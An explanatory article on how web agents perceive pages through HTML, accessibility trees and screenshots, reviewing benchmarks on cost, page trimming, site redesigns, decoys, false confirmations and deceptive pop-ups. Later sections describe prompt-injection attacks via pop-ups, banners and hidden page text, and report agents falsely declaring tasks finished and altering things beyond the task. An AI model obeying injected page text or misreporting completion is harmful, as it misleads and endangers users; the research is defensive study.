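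Some changes that help agents are more about task design than markup. Gao found that agents recovered better when error messages explained how to fix the problem, such as "Enter a five-digit postcode" instead of "Invalid input". Splitting a form into several steps added actions and wasn't shown to improve completion. Extra confirmation steps also added actions, but Gao didn't measure how many unwanted purchases they might prevent, so saving an agent a click isn't enough reason for a shop to remove them.

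Position may also matter. When both side banners in the newspaper study had real buttons, the agents clicked only the left one. When asked to find a discount code far down an endless page, they scrolled between 0.7 and 2.5 times on average before giving up or looking elsewhere. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may scroll further. Still, a shop loses nothing by putting the price and the "Buy" button near the top.

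Owners who give these repairs to a coding agent should ask it to test its own work. Huq and colleagues recommend giving coding agents accessibility guidance and runnable tests by default, then having them repair and retest in rounds.

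## Accessibility tree, HTML or screenshot: which input serves agents best

Site owners write the markup, but an agent's developers decide how much of it reaches the model. The accessibility tree is far shorter than HTML, and weaker models do better with it. Strong models have completed more tasks when given either full HTML, which costs about eight times as much, or a screenshot alongside the text. General-purpose models have mostly done much worse with a screenshot alone.

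### When more markup helps

In *Read More, Think More*, researchers at NEC tested 11 models on WorkArena, a set of office tasks on the business platform ServiceNow. The 330 tasks included filling in forms, filtering lists and ordering items from a catalogue, and each had a limit of 15 steps. The researchers ran every model with the accessibility tree and with HTML, and also ran those that accept images with the tree and a screenshot. With every input, the model acted on a page element by giving its number.

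| Model | Tree | HTML | Tree and screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning effort | 55.8% | 73.3% | 59.7% |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning effort | 49.1% | 57.9% | 55.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 67.0% | 53.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, large thinking budget | 45.5% | 56.7% | 48.5% |
| o3-mini | 39.7% | 32.1% | no image input |
| gpt-oss-120b | 46.7% | 38.8% | no image input |
| gpt-oss-20b | 46.4% | 27.6% | no image input |
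| Input tokens per step (GPT-5.1) | 6,720 | 56,653 | 7,446 |

gpt-oss-20b, a small model that anyone can download, came within 10 points of GPT-5.1 when given the accessibility tree, but was 46 points behind when given HTML. Longer reasoning also helped GPT-5.1 use the extra detail in HTML, increasing the format's benefit from 8.8 to 17.5 points.

Part of that gain came from the way the text was laid out. The tree was an indented outline, while the HTML had its usual tags. Putting the tree into tags as well reduced GPT-5.1's advantage with HTML from 17.5 points to 13.3. Turning the HTML into an indented outline reduced Gemini's advantage from 11.2 points to 2.7. Strong models still did better with HTML, but the information missing from the tree accounts for less of the difference than the main results suggest.

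The gains from HTML were also concentrated in a few kinds of tasks. Claude completed about 48 more tasks with HTML than with the tree, and about 39 of those involved filtering a list. Most of GPT-5.1's gain came from filtering and sorting. On the 90 catalogue orders, the tasks most like buying a lamp, both of these strong models did about as well with the tree as with HTML. Claude showed no overall difference, and GPT-5.1 completed about two more orders with HTML. The weaker gpt-oss-20b completed about 37 fewer orders with HTML than with the tree.

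### Covered buttons and invented numbers

To find out why HTML affected models differently, the researchers counted the actions that the browser couldn't carry out. Weak models often gave element numbers that didn't exist. HTML made this error much more common for gpt-oss-20b but hardly more common for GPT-5.1. Gemini made many more of these errors with HTML when its thinking budget was small, but avoided them when the budget was large.

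Other clicks failed because something covered the target, as the cookie dialog covers "Buy" in the lamp shop. HTML reduced these failures for all the models in the error analysis, and most for the strong ones. Unlike the tree, the HTML in the experiment included z-index, a style setting that determines which of two overlapping elements is in front. The researchers think strong models used this setting to work out which elements were covered.

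That explanation is still a hypothesis, because they didn't remove z-index and leave the rest of the HTML in place. The same team's later study, *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026), gives some evidence that other details matter too. They looked for the smallest details whose removal made an agent fail. In a small sample of 59 cases from WorkArena, the five most important attributes were an element's value, its id, its class, whether it was selected, and its click script. None of these directly gives the stacking order.

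Developers can also deal with covered buttons without sending the model any HTML. The agent software in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) removes everything hidden, covered or off the screen from the tree. In the lamp shop, this would stop an agent from clicking "Buy" through the cookie dialog, but it would have the same drawback as an inert background.

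The WorkArena results come from one business platform, and stronger models have appeared since. Newer models may make even better use of HTML, or they may need it less because they recover more easily from a failed click.

### What the extra text costs

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 at $3 per million input tokens as of May 2026. At that price and with the token counts above, a task that takes all 15 steps costs about $0.30 with the tree and $2.55 with HTML, not counting the model's output. Over 100 such tasks, HTML would cost about $225 more and produce about 15 more successes, or roughly $15 per additional success. The extra cost could be worth paying for work that would take an employee half an hour, but not for looking up a product's price.

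Giving the agent its recent history instead takes fewer tokens but helps less. When GPT-5.1 received the trees from its last nine steps as well as the current one, its success rate rose from 55.8% to 58.8% and its input grew to 39,011 tokens per step. Sending only what had changed at each step gave the same success rate with 13,670 tokens. Models with a history were less likely to repeat their last action. The history has to be relevant, though. *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that long records of unrelated tasks cut success from 40–50% to under 10% in the worst cases.

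### What a screenshot adds

On WorkArena, adding a screenshot to the accessibility tree used only about 700 more tokens per step, but it raised Claude's success rate by just 1.2 points and GPT-5.1's by 3.9. The benefit was much larger on *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 934 AI-generated tasks on small, self-contained websites. Gemini 3 Pro completed 75.9% of the tasks with the DOM and screenshots, and 59.2% with the DOM alone.

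Screenshots helped more on visually complex tasks. On tasks with the lowest visual complexity, Gemini 3 Pro scored 90.8% with screenshots and 87.4% without them. On tasks with the highest, it scored 55.8% with screenshots and 28.9% without. The visually complex tasks tended to be harder in other ways too, so the images may not explain the whole difference. Still, ServiceNow consists largely of forms and lists, which probably helps explain why screenshots helped so little on WorkArena.

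Leaving out screenshots didn't always save tokens. On WebForge's medium-difficulty tasks, Gemini 3 Flash used about 304,000 input tokens per task with screenshots. Without them, it used about 854,000 because it needed more than twice as many turns.

Leaving out the text usually does more harm. GPT-5 mini did far worse on ComponentBench without the tree. But Guan and colleagues also changed how the agent acted. It selected elements by identifier when it had the tree, and had to click at coordinates when it didn't. Some of the drop may therefore come from poor aim rather than from misunderstanding the page.

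Newer models show a similar gap. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 152 tasks across six mock Russian websites, including a bookshop, a hotel search and a railway ticket office, and checked the results against each site's own record of events. Qwen3.8-27B completed between 73.7% and 76.3% of tasks with the DOM and screenshots, depending on the software around it, and 48.0% with screenshots alone. Fara-1.5-9B, which is about a third of that size and which Microsoft designed to use computers by sight, completed 63.8% from screenshots, so training can evidently make up for much of the missing text.

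The surrounding software mattered almost as much as the input. GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate ranged from 59.2% to 79.6% across five agent programs that all supplied some form of page text. Each result comes from a single run, and Qwen3.8's screenshot test used different software from its other tests, so the 26-to-28-point gap is only a rough measure of what the DOM contributes.

Qwen3.8 also made different mistakes with each input. With both the DOM and screenshots, it declared every task finished, although about a quarter were not. With screenshots alone, it didn't report success on about a fifth of the tasks it had completed. The first mistake could leave a user with an unfinished order, and the second could lead to a duplicate order. The software may have caused part of this difference too, since each program lets a model end a task in its own way.

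Adding the accessibility tree to a screenshot doesn't always help. In *EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark of professional engineering software, the tree improved Kimi K3's score on 100 tasks, lowered Gemini 3.7 Flash's, and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's from 29.8 to 29.1. *EngiWorld* didn't test websites, though, and a web page usually has a fuller tree than a program built around a drawing.

Trees can also lack the names that make them useful. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026) examined collections of app screens and found that in the newer one, about 43% of the elements that needed a description had none. For input controls the figure was 73%, or 69% if hint text counts as a name. These figures are upper limits, because some of the elements were probably decorative. They are also much higher than the 25% of form fields that HTTP Archive found without a name on mobile web pages, so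 they are better evidence about apps than about websites. The paper recommends keeping the tree and using images to recover what it is missing.

### When a site is redesigned

Developers also have to consider what happens when a site changes. Lù and colleagues worried that new code could confuse agents that read text, and a new design could confuse those that use screenshots. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) tested both kinds of agent on six versions each of an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, built in the styles of different periods of the web. The goals, 231 in all, were the same across versions. The oldest versions have simple HTML but awkward layouts, such as a search box at the bottom of the page. A more modern version has more complicated code and uses icons in place of some labels.

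The table gives the success rates of two small open models without extra training. A numbered screenshot has a numbered mark on each element the agent can use.

| Model and input | Average | Worst version | Best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B, HTML | 24.3% | 20.4% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, tree | 23.0% | 19.4% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, numbered screenshot | about 12% | 2.6% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, plain screenshot | 0.6% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
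| Gemma 3 12B, HTML | 15.3% | 12.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B, tree | 18.3% | 15.2% | 21.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B, numbered screenshot | about 11% | 7.4% | 14.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B, plain screenshot | 8.8% | 8.1% | 10.7% |

Ishmam and Marino conclude that agents using screenshots are more vulnerable to redesigns. Qwen's results with numbered screenshots support this, since its success rate varied by 18.8 points between versions, compared with about 8 points with the tree. Gemma's results provide much weaker support. Its scores varied about as much with numbered screenshots as with HTML, and they varied least with plain screenshots, though they were low. Qwen's plain-screenshot scores also hardly varied, but only because it failed nearly every task.

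All of these models do poorly on the tasks, which people completed 97.1% of the time. Strong models might handle both old layouts and new code better. Each version also changed the code, the appearance and the steps required for a task, so the experiment can't establish which change lowered performance. When Gao changed only the appearance of components, the score of agents using marked screenshots fell by just two points.

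An agent that reads text can still get worse at later versions of a site if it is trained on only one. Ishmam and Marino trained Qwen3 4B, a text-only model, on successful attempts recorded with the accessibility tree. When they trained it on the oldest version of the sites, its success rate rose from 22.0% to 23.0% on that version but fell from 18.8% to 9.7% on the fifth. Training on five versions worked much better, with the model scoring about 31% on those five and 29.7% on the sixth, which it hadn't trained on. There was no matching test with screenshots, so agents that use them may become just as brittle after narrow training.

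### Trimming the tree

Even the accessibility tree contains far more than most tasks need. *Region4Web* (Kwon and Lee, 2026) examined recorded tasks on 137 real websites, where the average page had 2,473 elements. The median number of actions on a page was six, and more than half of the actions that stayed on a page left its structure unchanged. Most of what an agent reads at each step is therefore irrelevant or already read.

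Most agents can't skip ahead by heading or landmark as blind users do, but their software can shorten the accessibility tree before the model receives it. A user who skips too far can go back, but the shortened tree may give the model no sign that anything was removed.

Kwon and Lee shorten the tree by dividing it into regions with a common purpose, such as a search form or a product card. A very small model works up from the bottom of the tree and classifies each element as belonging with its parent or starting a new region. The classification is based on the element's role, its depth in the tree, whether it has a name, and what is beneath it. A small language model then describes each region. For a product card, the description might include the product's name and price and the option to add it to the basket.

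When the agent opens a page, its main model uses these descriptions to select the regions that matter to the task. It then receives those regions in full and a short label for each of the others. While the agent stays on the page, the software keeps this selection and adds any content that changes. If something seems to be missing, the model can request the whole page.

Landmarks play almost no part in this. Kwon and Lee used GPT-5 mini to prepare training examples for the small models, and they told it that landmarks group content "by page position, not by purpose". It therefore had to look inside each landmark for smaller regions. This makes sense for a shop, where the main landmark might contain 40 products, filters and a newsletter form. It also means that adding a main landmark may do little for this kind of agent.

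On WorkArena's older counterpart WebArena, which has 812 tasks on copies of websites such as a shop and a forum, Kwon and Lee's method shortened the input by 43% on average across four models, from 6,437 to 3,671 tokens per step. The average success rate rose by 2.3 points. They also tested the parts of the method separately, using GPT-5.1 on 165 of the tasks:

| Input | Success rate | Tokens per step |
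|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tree | 48.5% | 5,410 |
| Grouped by purpose, nothing removed | 50.3% | 5,922 |
| Trimmed element by element | 46.1% | 4,013 |
| Grouped by purpose, then trimmed | 53.9% | 3,814 |

Trimming single elements saved tokens but led to about four fewer successes, while grouping elements before trimming led to about nine more. These differences are small, so chance could explain some of them. Token savings were also smaller over a whole task than per step, because choosing the regions uses tokens too. GPT-5.1 requested the whole page at least once in 38.1% of tasks.

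Simpler trimming rules have had mixed results. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) describes a test of fixed rules on three agents, each with two models. The rules reduced token use in all six combinations, but success rose in three and fell slightly in the other three.

Trimming can also take more time than it saves. When Enomoto and colleagues compared 11 ways of shortening HTML, including doing nothing and choosing elements at random, the methods that used a language model to help choose what to keep were accurate but slow. One of them, FocusAgent, took 106 seconds for an average WorkArena page. Searching the page for elements that resembled the task took at most a few seconds, but missed more of what the agent needed.

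The best compromise between speed and success was a short program that Enomoto and colleagues had tuned for each benchmark. On WorkArena, it cut the time per step from 65.7 seconds to 30.2 and kept 84% of the original successes. On WebLinx, a collection of steps recorded on real websites, it made the agent 3.1 times faster and kept 89% of the successes.

A program tuned to trim one site's pages may remove what an agent needs on another. Removing all visible text took away something essential in 59.5% of the WebLinx cases but only 30.5% of the WorkArena cases, where attributes such as an element's value mattered more. A company that runs an agent on its own software can tune the program to that software, but the maker of a general shopping agent can't do so for every shop.

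### What trimming loses when markup is poor

Software that shortens a page has to infer what each element is for, and poor markup gives it less information to use. Enomoto and colleagues describe a control that the search methods dropped because its text shared no words with the task. Their tuned program kept the control by applying a rule about the page's structure.

The same thing could happen in the lamp shop. If a user asks an agent to "order the desk lamp", a search for matching words would find the heading "Arc desk lamp" but might drop "Buy", the one control the agent needs. A rule that keeps every button would save the repaired version, which is a real `<button>`, but not the original `div`.

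Real sites are often much messier. Kwon and Lee collected nearly 22,000 pages from 253 websites and used GPT-5 mini to divide them into regions. A second check rejected any page with even one bad region, and only 9.3% of the pages passed. Kwon and Lee mostly blame the websites for this, not the model. They trained their small models on the pages that passed and tested the method on WebArena, whose accessibility trees are consistently good. They expect weaker results on pages that use canvas or markup without proper roles.

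Their software does try to compensate for some common faults. If a link or image has no name, it adds the link's address or the image's file location from the DOM, so an unnamed link to `/basket` would make sense to the agent. It also keeps some generic boxes that other tools remove, because they show which items belong together. But these repairs change only the text that the agent's model receives, not the browser's own accessibility tree, so a blind customer's screen reader still has no proper name to announce.

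## What pop-ups, decoys and false confirmations do to agents

Agents that read the accessibility tree get stuck much less often than agents that work from screenshots, but they aren't clearly better at noticing misleading content. With either input, agents choose the wrong one of several similar products and accept confirmations of changes that the site never saved. The tree leaves out some distractions, such as bright colours, but it keeps the page's words and numbers, which contain most of the harmful ones.

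### Websites broken on purpose

The most informative test is BreakingWeb, a benchmark that *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* introduced in September 2026. Its designers built copies of seven websites, including Gmail, Amazon, Reddit and Booking, and wrote 519 tasks for them. An agent attempts each task twice, once when the site works normally and once when something goes wrong. The instruction and success criteria stay the same, so the difference between the two scores measures the effect of the problem.

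A program judges each attempt by comparing the site's records from before and after the attempt. When the task is to mark five unread invoices as read, the agent fails if it marks only four or changes any other email.

Every problem had to follow five design rules. It had to occur the same way on each run, leave some sign that it had happened, and allow a competent user to recover with a few extra actions. It also had to test mainly one ability, such as checking a result or waiting for a slow page, and resemble a problem found on real sites.

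Decoys, which are near-copies of the right product, message or contact, appear 294 times in BreakingWeb. False confirmations, in which the site reports saving a change but doesn't save it, appear 210 times. Pop-ups, banners and overlays appear only 17 times, so BreakingWeb is a much better test of decoys and false confirmations than of pop-ups.

In one task, the user asks the agent to add the cheapest item in the Electronics category, a $7.99 charging cable, to the basket. The altered shop has three more cables at the same price: a "Pro Edition", a two-pack and a refurbished one. The first two attempts to add anything to the basket also fail, though the site shows them as successful. An agent has to check the basket to find out that it is empty.

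This task is arguably unfair, because all four cables fit the instruction and only the original counts as correct. But decoys don't seem to explain most of the failures. Agents' pass rates fell by 4.8 points in a subset of tasks with only decoys. Where the only problem was that the site silently failed to save changes, they fell by 51.5 points, and with both problems they fell by 57.1. These groups contain different tasks, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

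Across all 519 pairs, the pass rates of six text-reading agents fell by 17.9 to 27.6 points. The models were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Models released since then may be more careful.

Four people also attempted 140 of the tasks, with different people doing the normal and altered versions of each. Their pass rate on first attempts fell from 76.4% on the normal versions to 66.4% on the altered ones, and from 80.7% to 75.0% when they repeated the same task straight away. The paper compares agents with people's repeat attempts, and on that basis agents lost three to five times as much as people. First attempts are the fairer comparison because agents got no practice run, and against those agents lost about two to three times as much. On repeat attempts, people's largest drop (15.6 points) was on tasks that mainly tested picking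 the right target, which supports the suspicion that some decoys are ambiguous.

### The same models with the tree and with screenshots

The body of the paper describes the text input as the page's DOM, but the agents' prompt and sample page in the appendix show a filtered accessibility tree. This tree leaves out hidden and covered elements and labels blocking dialogs "OVERLAY". The results therefore apply to a tree that software has already filtered and labeled.

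Three of the models also attempted every task with screenshots alone. The last column of this table gives the drop as a share of each agent's score on the normal sites:

| Model and input | Normal sites | Altered sites | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, tree | 72.1% | 44.5% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, screenshots | 28.1% | 13.1% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4, tree | 61.3% | 35.1% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4, screenshots | 10.2% | 5.6% | 45% |
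| Claude Opus 4.7, tree | 54.5% | 31.6% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, screenshots | 33.7% | 15.8% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, tree | 33.1% | 15.2% | 54% |

Gemini lost 38% of its successes with the tree and 53% with screenshots. Its drop in percentage points was larger with the tree (27.6, compared with 15.0) because its success rate started much higher there. All three models that ran both ways lost a larger share of their successes with screenshots, although the difference for GPT-5.4 is tiny. This suggests that the tree makes agents more robust.

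GPT-5.4 mini's results cast doubt on that conclusion. It read the tree, started with about the same success rate as Opus did with screenshots, and lost about the same share of its successes. Qwen3-VL-235B, which also read the tree, fell from 21.2% to 9.1%, losing 57% of its successes. Perhaps weak agents lose a large share of their successes with any input, and screenshots matter only because they make an agent weaker.

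The two groups also used different software. The text-reading agents ran in Browser Use and chose elements by reference, while the screenshot agents ran in BrowserGym and clicked at coordinates. Only the text-reading agents received the page's address, their last action and any error message. An agent that doesn't know its last click failed is less likely to recover, whether it reads text or screenshots. A fairer test would give both groups this information and use tasks on which they did equally well to begin with.

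### Getting stuck and stopping too soon

BreakingWeb sorts the failed runs on altered sites by how they ended. In a belief failure, the agent declares the task finished although a required change is missing. In an action failure, it gets stuck, usually by repeating the same action, and never finishes. Among the text-reading agents, 75% of failures were belief failures and 7% were action failures. Among the screenshot agents, the shares were 42% and 57%. Nearly all the rest were overreach, in which the agent made every required change but also altered something it should have left alone.

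These shares could give the impression that reading the tree makes agents much easier to fool. Counting every run on the altered sites, including the successful ones, gives a different picture. For the three models that ran both ways, the outcomes were roughly:

| Outcome | Tree | Screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 37% | 11% |
| Belief failure | 39% | 33% |
| Overreach | 12% | under 1% |
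| Action failure | 5% | 44% |
| Unclassified, mostly never finished | 7% | 12% |

When agents had the accessibility tree, action failures almost disappeared and belief failures rose only slightly. Part of that rise probably came from agents getting far enough to make the mistake, since a screenshot agent that can't submit a form never sees the false confirmation that follows. Overreach probably rose for the same reason. When the screenshot agents declared a task finished, they were wrong 65% to 94% of the time, compared with 54% to 65% for the same models with the tree.

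The unclassified runs don't change the overall pattern. If all of them counted as action failures, the share of failures in which the agent got stuck would be about 18% for the six text-reading agents and 63% for the screenshot agents.

In a typical belief failure, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return on the shopping site, received a false success message, and finished at step 5 without checking the order's status. It completed the same task on the normal site. Waiting for a confirmation, as blind users do, wouldn't have helped because the confirmation was false. The agent needed to open the order and read its status.

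The text-reading agents failed 70% of the runs that contained a false success. Their prompt had told them to verify that the task was complete before finishing, so a reminder evidently isn't enough. Allowing more actions doesn't help much either. The designers repeated 36 runs in which Opus had failed after reaching the 40-action limit, and with a limit of 60 it still failed 28.

### Pop-ups written to match the user's request

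Older experiments are still useful because BreakingWeb has so few pop-ups. In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) tested agents built on five models of the time. Each pop-up contained a short version of the user's request, an instruction to click a particular spot, and the word "OK" styled like a button.

On 50 easy tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, agents that saw only screenshots clicked the pop-up on an average of 93% of the steps where it appeared. Agents that had the accessibility tree and a numbered screenshot clicked it on 92%. Adding the tree didn't protect these agents, though the researchers didn't test agents with the tree alone.

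The two kinds of agent responded to different parts of the pop-up. Zhang and colleagues read the reasoning that agents wrote before 50 successful attacks on each kind of agent. The screenshot agents mentioned the fake "OK" button in 52% of cases and the summary of the user's request in 2%. The agents with the accessibility tree mentioned the button in 6% and the summary in 62%. For these agents, the summary also appeared in the pop-up's alt text. The alt text strengthened the attack, since emptying it lowered GPT-4 Turbo's click rate from 92% to 68%.

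Adding "ADVERTISEMENT:" to the start of the pop-up's alt text helped a little. It lowered the same rate from 92% to 77%, and from 62% to 57% on a set of web tasks with GPT-4o. These pop-ups were hostile and designed to match the task, so the results are only indirect evidence about honest labels like the one in the repaired lamp shop.

This was also close to a worst case, because the attacker knew what the user wanted. When a model had to guess the user's request from the screen, GPT-4 Turbo clicked the pop-up on 54% of steps when given only screenshots and on 34% when also given the accessibility tree, so the tree may have helped in this case.

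Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Caution for the Environment*, studied distractions that weren't attacks. They made 1,198 simulated screens with pop-up offers, invented search results, irrelevant products or misleading chat messages, and asked models for a single next action. Some models received only the screenshot, while others also received a written list of the available actions. The list describes the agent's options in words, as an accessibility tree does, but it isn't one.

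On the pop-up screens, where the right action was to dismiss the box, three of the models did as follows:

| Model and input | Correct | Distracted | Invalid action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, screenshot | 87% | 7% | 7% |
| GPT-4o, screenshot and list | 73% | 26% | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, screenshot | 77% | 12% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, screenshot and list | 78% | 22% | under 1% |
| Qwen-VL-chat, screenshot | under 1% | 16% | 84% |
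| Qwen-VL-chat, screenshot and list | 20% | 76% | 5% |

For Qwen, the list mostly turned unusable answers into usable ones. Nearly all of the few valid actions it produced without the list followed the distraction, compared with about 80% when it had the list. GPT-4o's result is more worrying, because it could already act on most screens without the list, and the list made it choose the pop-up more often. On the product screens, though, its distraction rate fell slightly with the list, from 8% to 6%.

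These models are at least two years old, and taking a single action on a simulated screen is very different from completing a task. Still, the results resemble BreakingWeb's in that text makes an agent much better at acting but doesn't reliably improve its choices.

### Extra items and wrong totals

Pop-ups still disrupt more recent agents. In Bai and colleagues' StressWeb tests, pop-ups lowered the average share of checkpoints passed from 54% to 43%, a bigger drop than noisy markup caused. People still completed every task and needed fewer than three extra steps on average. The agents received HTML and screenshots together, so the result doesn't show how much each input contributed to the drop.

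Shi, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, tested five models on 45 shopping tasks with deceptive features. The agents received a screenshot and the accessibility tree. When given only a general warning that websites may not be trustworthy, GPT-5.1 never clicked an ordinary promotional pop-up, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 interacted with it in 62% of runs. When the pop-up matched the user's goal, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interacted with it in every run.

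Changes to the basket were harder for all of them. In some tasks the shop added an item the user hadn't asked for, such as a donation, and in others it showed a total 20% too high. With the general warning, every model went ahead in every run that reached that stage. When Shi and colleagues gave the agents explicit rules to check the basket and add up the prices, the models went ahead with unwanted items in only 11% to 27% of runs but still accepted the wrong total in 75% to 100%.

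When the total was wrong, GPT-5.1 accepted it every time, whether it was given a plain screenshot, a screenshot and the tree, or a numbered screenshot. It completed 23%, 50% and 63% of the tasks respectively. These tests had no text-only condition, but even with a tree that accurately listed an item at $49 and a total of $58.80, the agent would still have to check the arithmetic.

The tree can also show a deception that a screenshot doesn't. In one case, the shop changed a link's destination but not its appearance, so the change was visible only in the tree. Although the agents had the tree, they followed the link in every run with the general warning and in 84% to 100% of runs with the explicit rules.

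### Colour, size and position

The accessibility tree should protect agents most from distractions that depend on appearance. In *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) changed how items looked on five real websites while keeping their content the same, and measured how often four agents clicked them. Background contrast, item size, position and the clarity of an item's card strongly influenced the agents' clicks. Font styling, text colour and image clarity had only minor effects.

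An accessibility tree leaves out contrast, size and the visual clarity of a card, so an agent that reads only the tree can't respond to them. The agent also misses accurate information that appearance can provide, such as the size of a Delete button or the lamp shop's painted "Ad" badge.

The accessibility tree keeps some information about position. It usually doesn't tell the agent where an item is on the screen, but it lists items in the order of the markup, so the top search result normally still comes first. In one BreakingWeb task, Claude Opus 4.7 had to buy the best-value kitchen product with a five-star rating. It sorted the products by rating, then bought the first result, a decoy, without comparing it with the others. A shop that sells its top positions could therefore influence agents that never receive a picture of the page.

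### Removing distractions before the agent reads the page

Software that trims the accessibility tree to save tokens could also remove distractions. In *FOCUSAGENT*, Kerboua, Omidi Shayegan and colleagues (2025) use a small model to choose which lines to keep. The model receives the user's task and the tree with numbered lines, and replies with the ranges that seem relevant. It is instructed to keep a line when in doubt. The software deletes the other lines, leaves a note of how many it removed, and passes the result to the agent's main model.

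On ordinary tasks, this roughly halved the tree at a small cost in success:

| Benchmark and main model | Success, full tree | Success, filtered tree | Tree removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkArena, GPT-4.1 | 53.0% | 51.5% | 51% |
| WorkArena, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56.7% | 52.7% | 50% |
| WebArena, GPT-4.1 | 36.5% | 32.3% | 59% |
| WebArena, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 44.6% | 39.9% | 51% |

Any one of these losses could be due to chance, but all four results are losses, so filtering probably does make agents fail a few more tasks in every hundred.

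Kerboua and colleagues then tested a version of the filter against attacks on 114 forum tasks. The attacks used banners and pop-ups containing instructions for the agent that a sighted user wouldn't see.

| Attack and main model | Attack succeeded, full tree | Attack succeeded, filtered | Task completed, full tree | Task completed, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banner, GPT-4.1 | 32.4% | 0.9% | 34.8% | 42.1% |
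| Banner, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.5% | 2.6% | 55.2% | 51.8% |
| Pop-up, GPT-4.1 | 90.4% | 1.0% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Pop-up, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 81.6% | 0.9% | 2.6% | 1.8% |

The filter worked well against banners. It also nearly eliminated successful pop-up attacks, but the agents still failed almost every task. The malicious instructions were in the name of the button that closed the pop-up, so the filter dropped the button along with them. The pop-up then stayed open and blocked everything behind it, and the agent had no way of knowing why its clicks didn't work. (Without any attack, the same agents completed 51.8% and 61.4% of these tasks.)

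This version of the agent also had a prompt warning it about attacks, so the improvement may not be due to the filter alone. The few banner attacks that succeeded were mostly on pages with little other content, such as a "404 Not Found" page, where the filter had little else to keep.

Kerboua and colleagues suggest cleaning the malicious text from the button instead of removing the button. Another format they tried might be a simple way to do this. For lines that would otherwise be dropped, it removed the name but kept the reference and role, so the agent would still have an unnamed button to press. GPT-4.1 completed 53.9% of WorkArena tasks with this format, although the format shortened the tree by only 22%. They didn't test it against pop-ups.

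Filtering is also unlikely to help with false confirmations. "Order placed" is exactly the kind of line that a good filter should keep.

### Failures the tree removes, keeps and adds

The experiments compare different models, software and tasks, so they don't support a single figure for how distractible each input makes an agent. They do allow a rough sorting of the failures:

| Failure | With the tree instead of a screenshot |
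|---|---|
| Missing a control or repeating a useless click | Much rarer |
| Responding to contrast, size or visual clarity | Removed |
| Noticing an advertisement that is only an image | Rare, unless the markup gives it text |
| Accepting a false confirmation | Kept |
| Choosing a decoy or simply the first result | Kept |
| Missing an extra item or a wrong total | Probably kept |
| Following a pop-up's words | Kept |
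| Following text that isn't on the screen | Added |
| Overlooking a warning that is only visual | Added |
| Clicking something that a dialog covers | Added, unless software removes covered elements |
| Being unable to close a pop-up | Added, if a filter drops its button |

The first row has the strongest evidence, because the same three models went from getting stuck in nearly half of their runs to rarely getting stuck. The second row follows from what the tree contains. Extra items and wrong totals are marked "probably" because no one tested them with the tree alone.

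The failures that the accessibility tree adds come mostly from mismatches between the tree and the screen, so an agent that receives both has some chance of catching them. It has less chance of catching failures that the tree carries over from the screen. A false "Saved" message, for example, appears in both the screenshot and the tree, so comparing them doesn't reveal that it's false.

BreakingWeb recommends that agents reread the relevant part of the site before they finish. Since the prompt's reminder to verify didn't get them to do this, agent software could enforce it, for example by reloading the basket after a purchase and comparing it with the user's request. BreakingWeb didn't test such a check, which would take extra steps and still depend on the model noticing a wrong item or total.

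Site owners can prevent accidental false confirmations. In the repaired lamp shop, the `buy()` script should write "Arc desk lamp added to basket" only after the shop's server has saved the change. If the script writes the message as soon as the customer presses the button and the request then fails, blind customers and agents will get a clear, well-marked confirmation of something that didn't happen.

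## Hidden and misleading text in the accessibility tree

A user watching the agent might question a false "Saved" message because it appears on the screen. Other misleading text exists only in the accessibility tree, because the browser doesn't check whether the names and descriptions that page authors write match what it displays.

This works well enough for screen readers because wrong labels are usually careless mistakes. W3C's naming procedure has a fallback for a field with no label, but it has no way to correct a false label on a button. Agents are more likely to attract hostile authors, since an agent may be logged in to its user's email or have the user's card details. Anyone who controls some of a page's text, such as an advertiser or a reviewer, can try prompt injection, which means placing text in a page so that an agent treats it as an instruction.

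### Hidden instructions on real pages

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for about 4,000 typical phrasings of such instructions and checked the matches. They confirmed 12,075 instances on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Two other search services brought the total to 15,387. The true number must be higher, because the search could find only the listed phrasings.

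About 87% of the instances were invisible to people, but most of these would not reach an agent that reads only the accessibility tree. Roughly 70% of all instances were in response headers (data sent with a page), code comments, metadata and similar places, which browsers leave out of the tree. An agent that receives raw HTML would get the comments and metadata.

Instructions hidden in ordinary page elements are a bigger problem for the accessibility tree. Only 281 of them were hidden with the style settings that remove text from both the screen and the tree. The more common methods changed the text's appearance or position, which hides it from people but usually leaves it in the tree.

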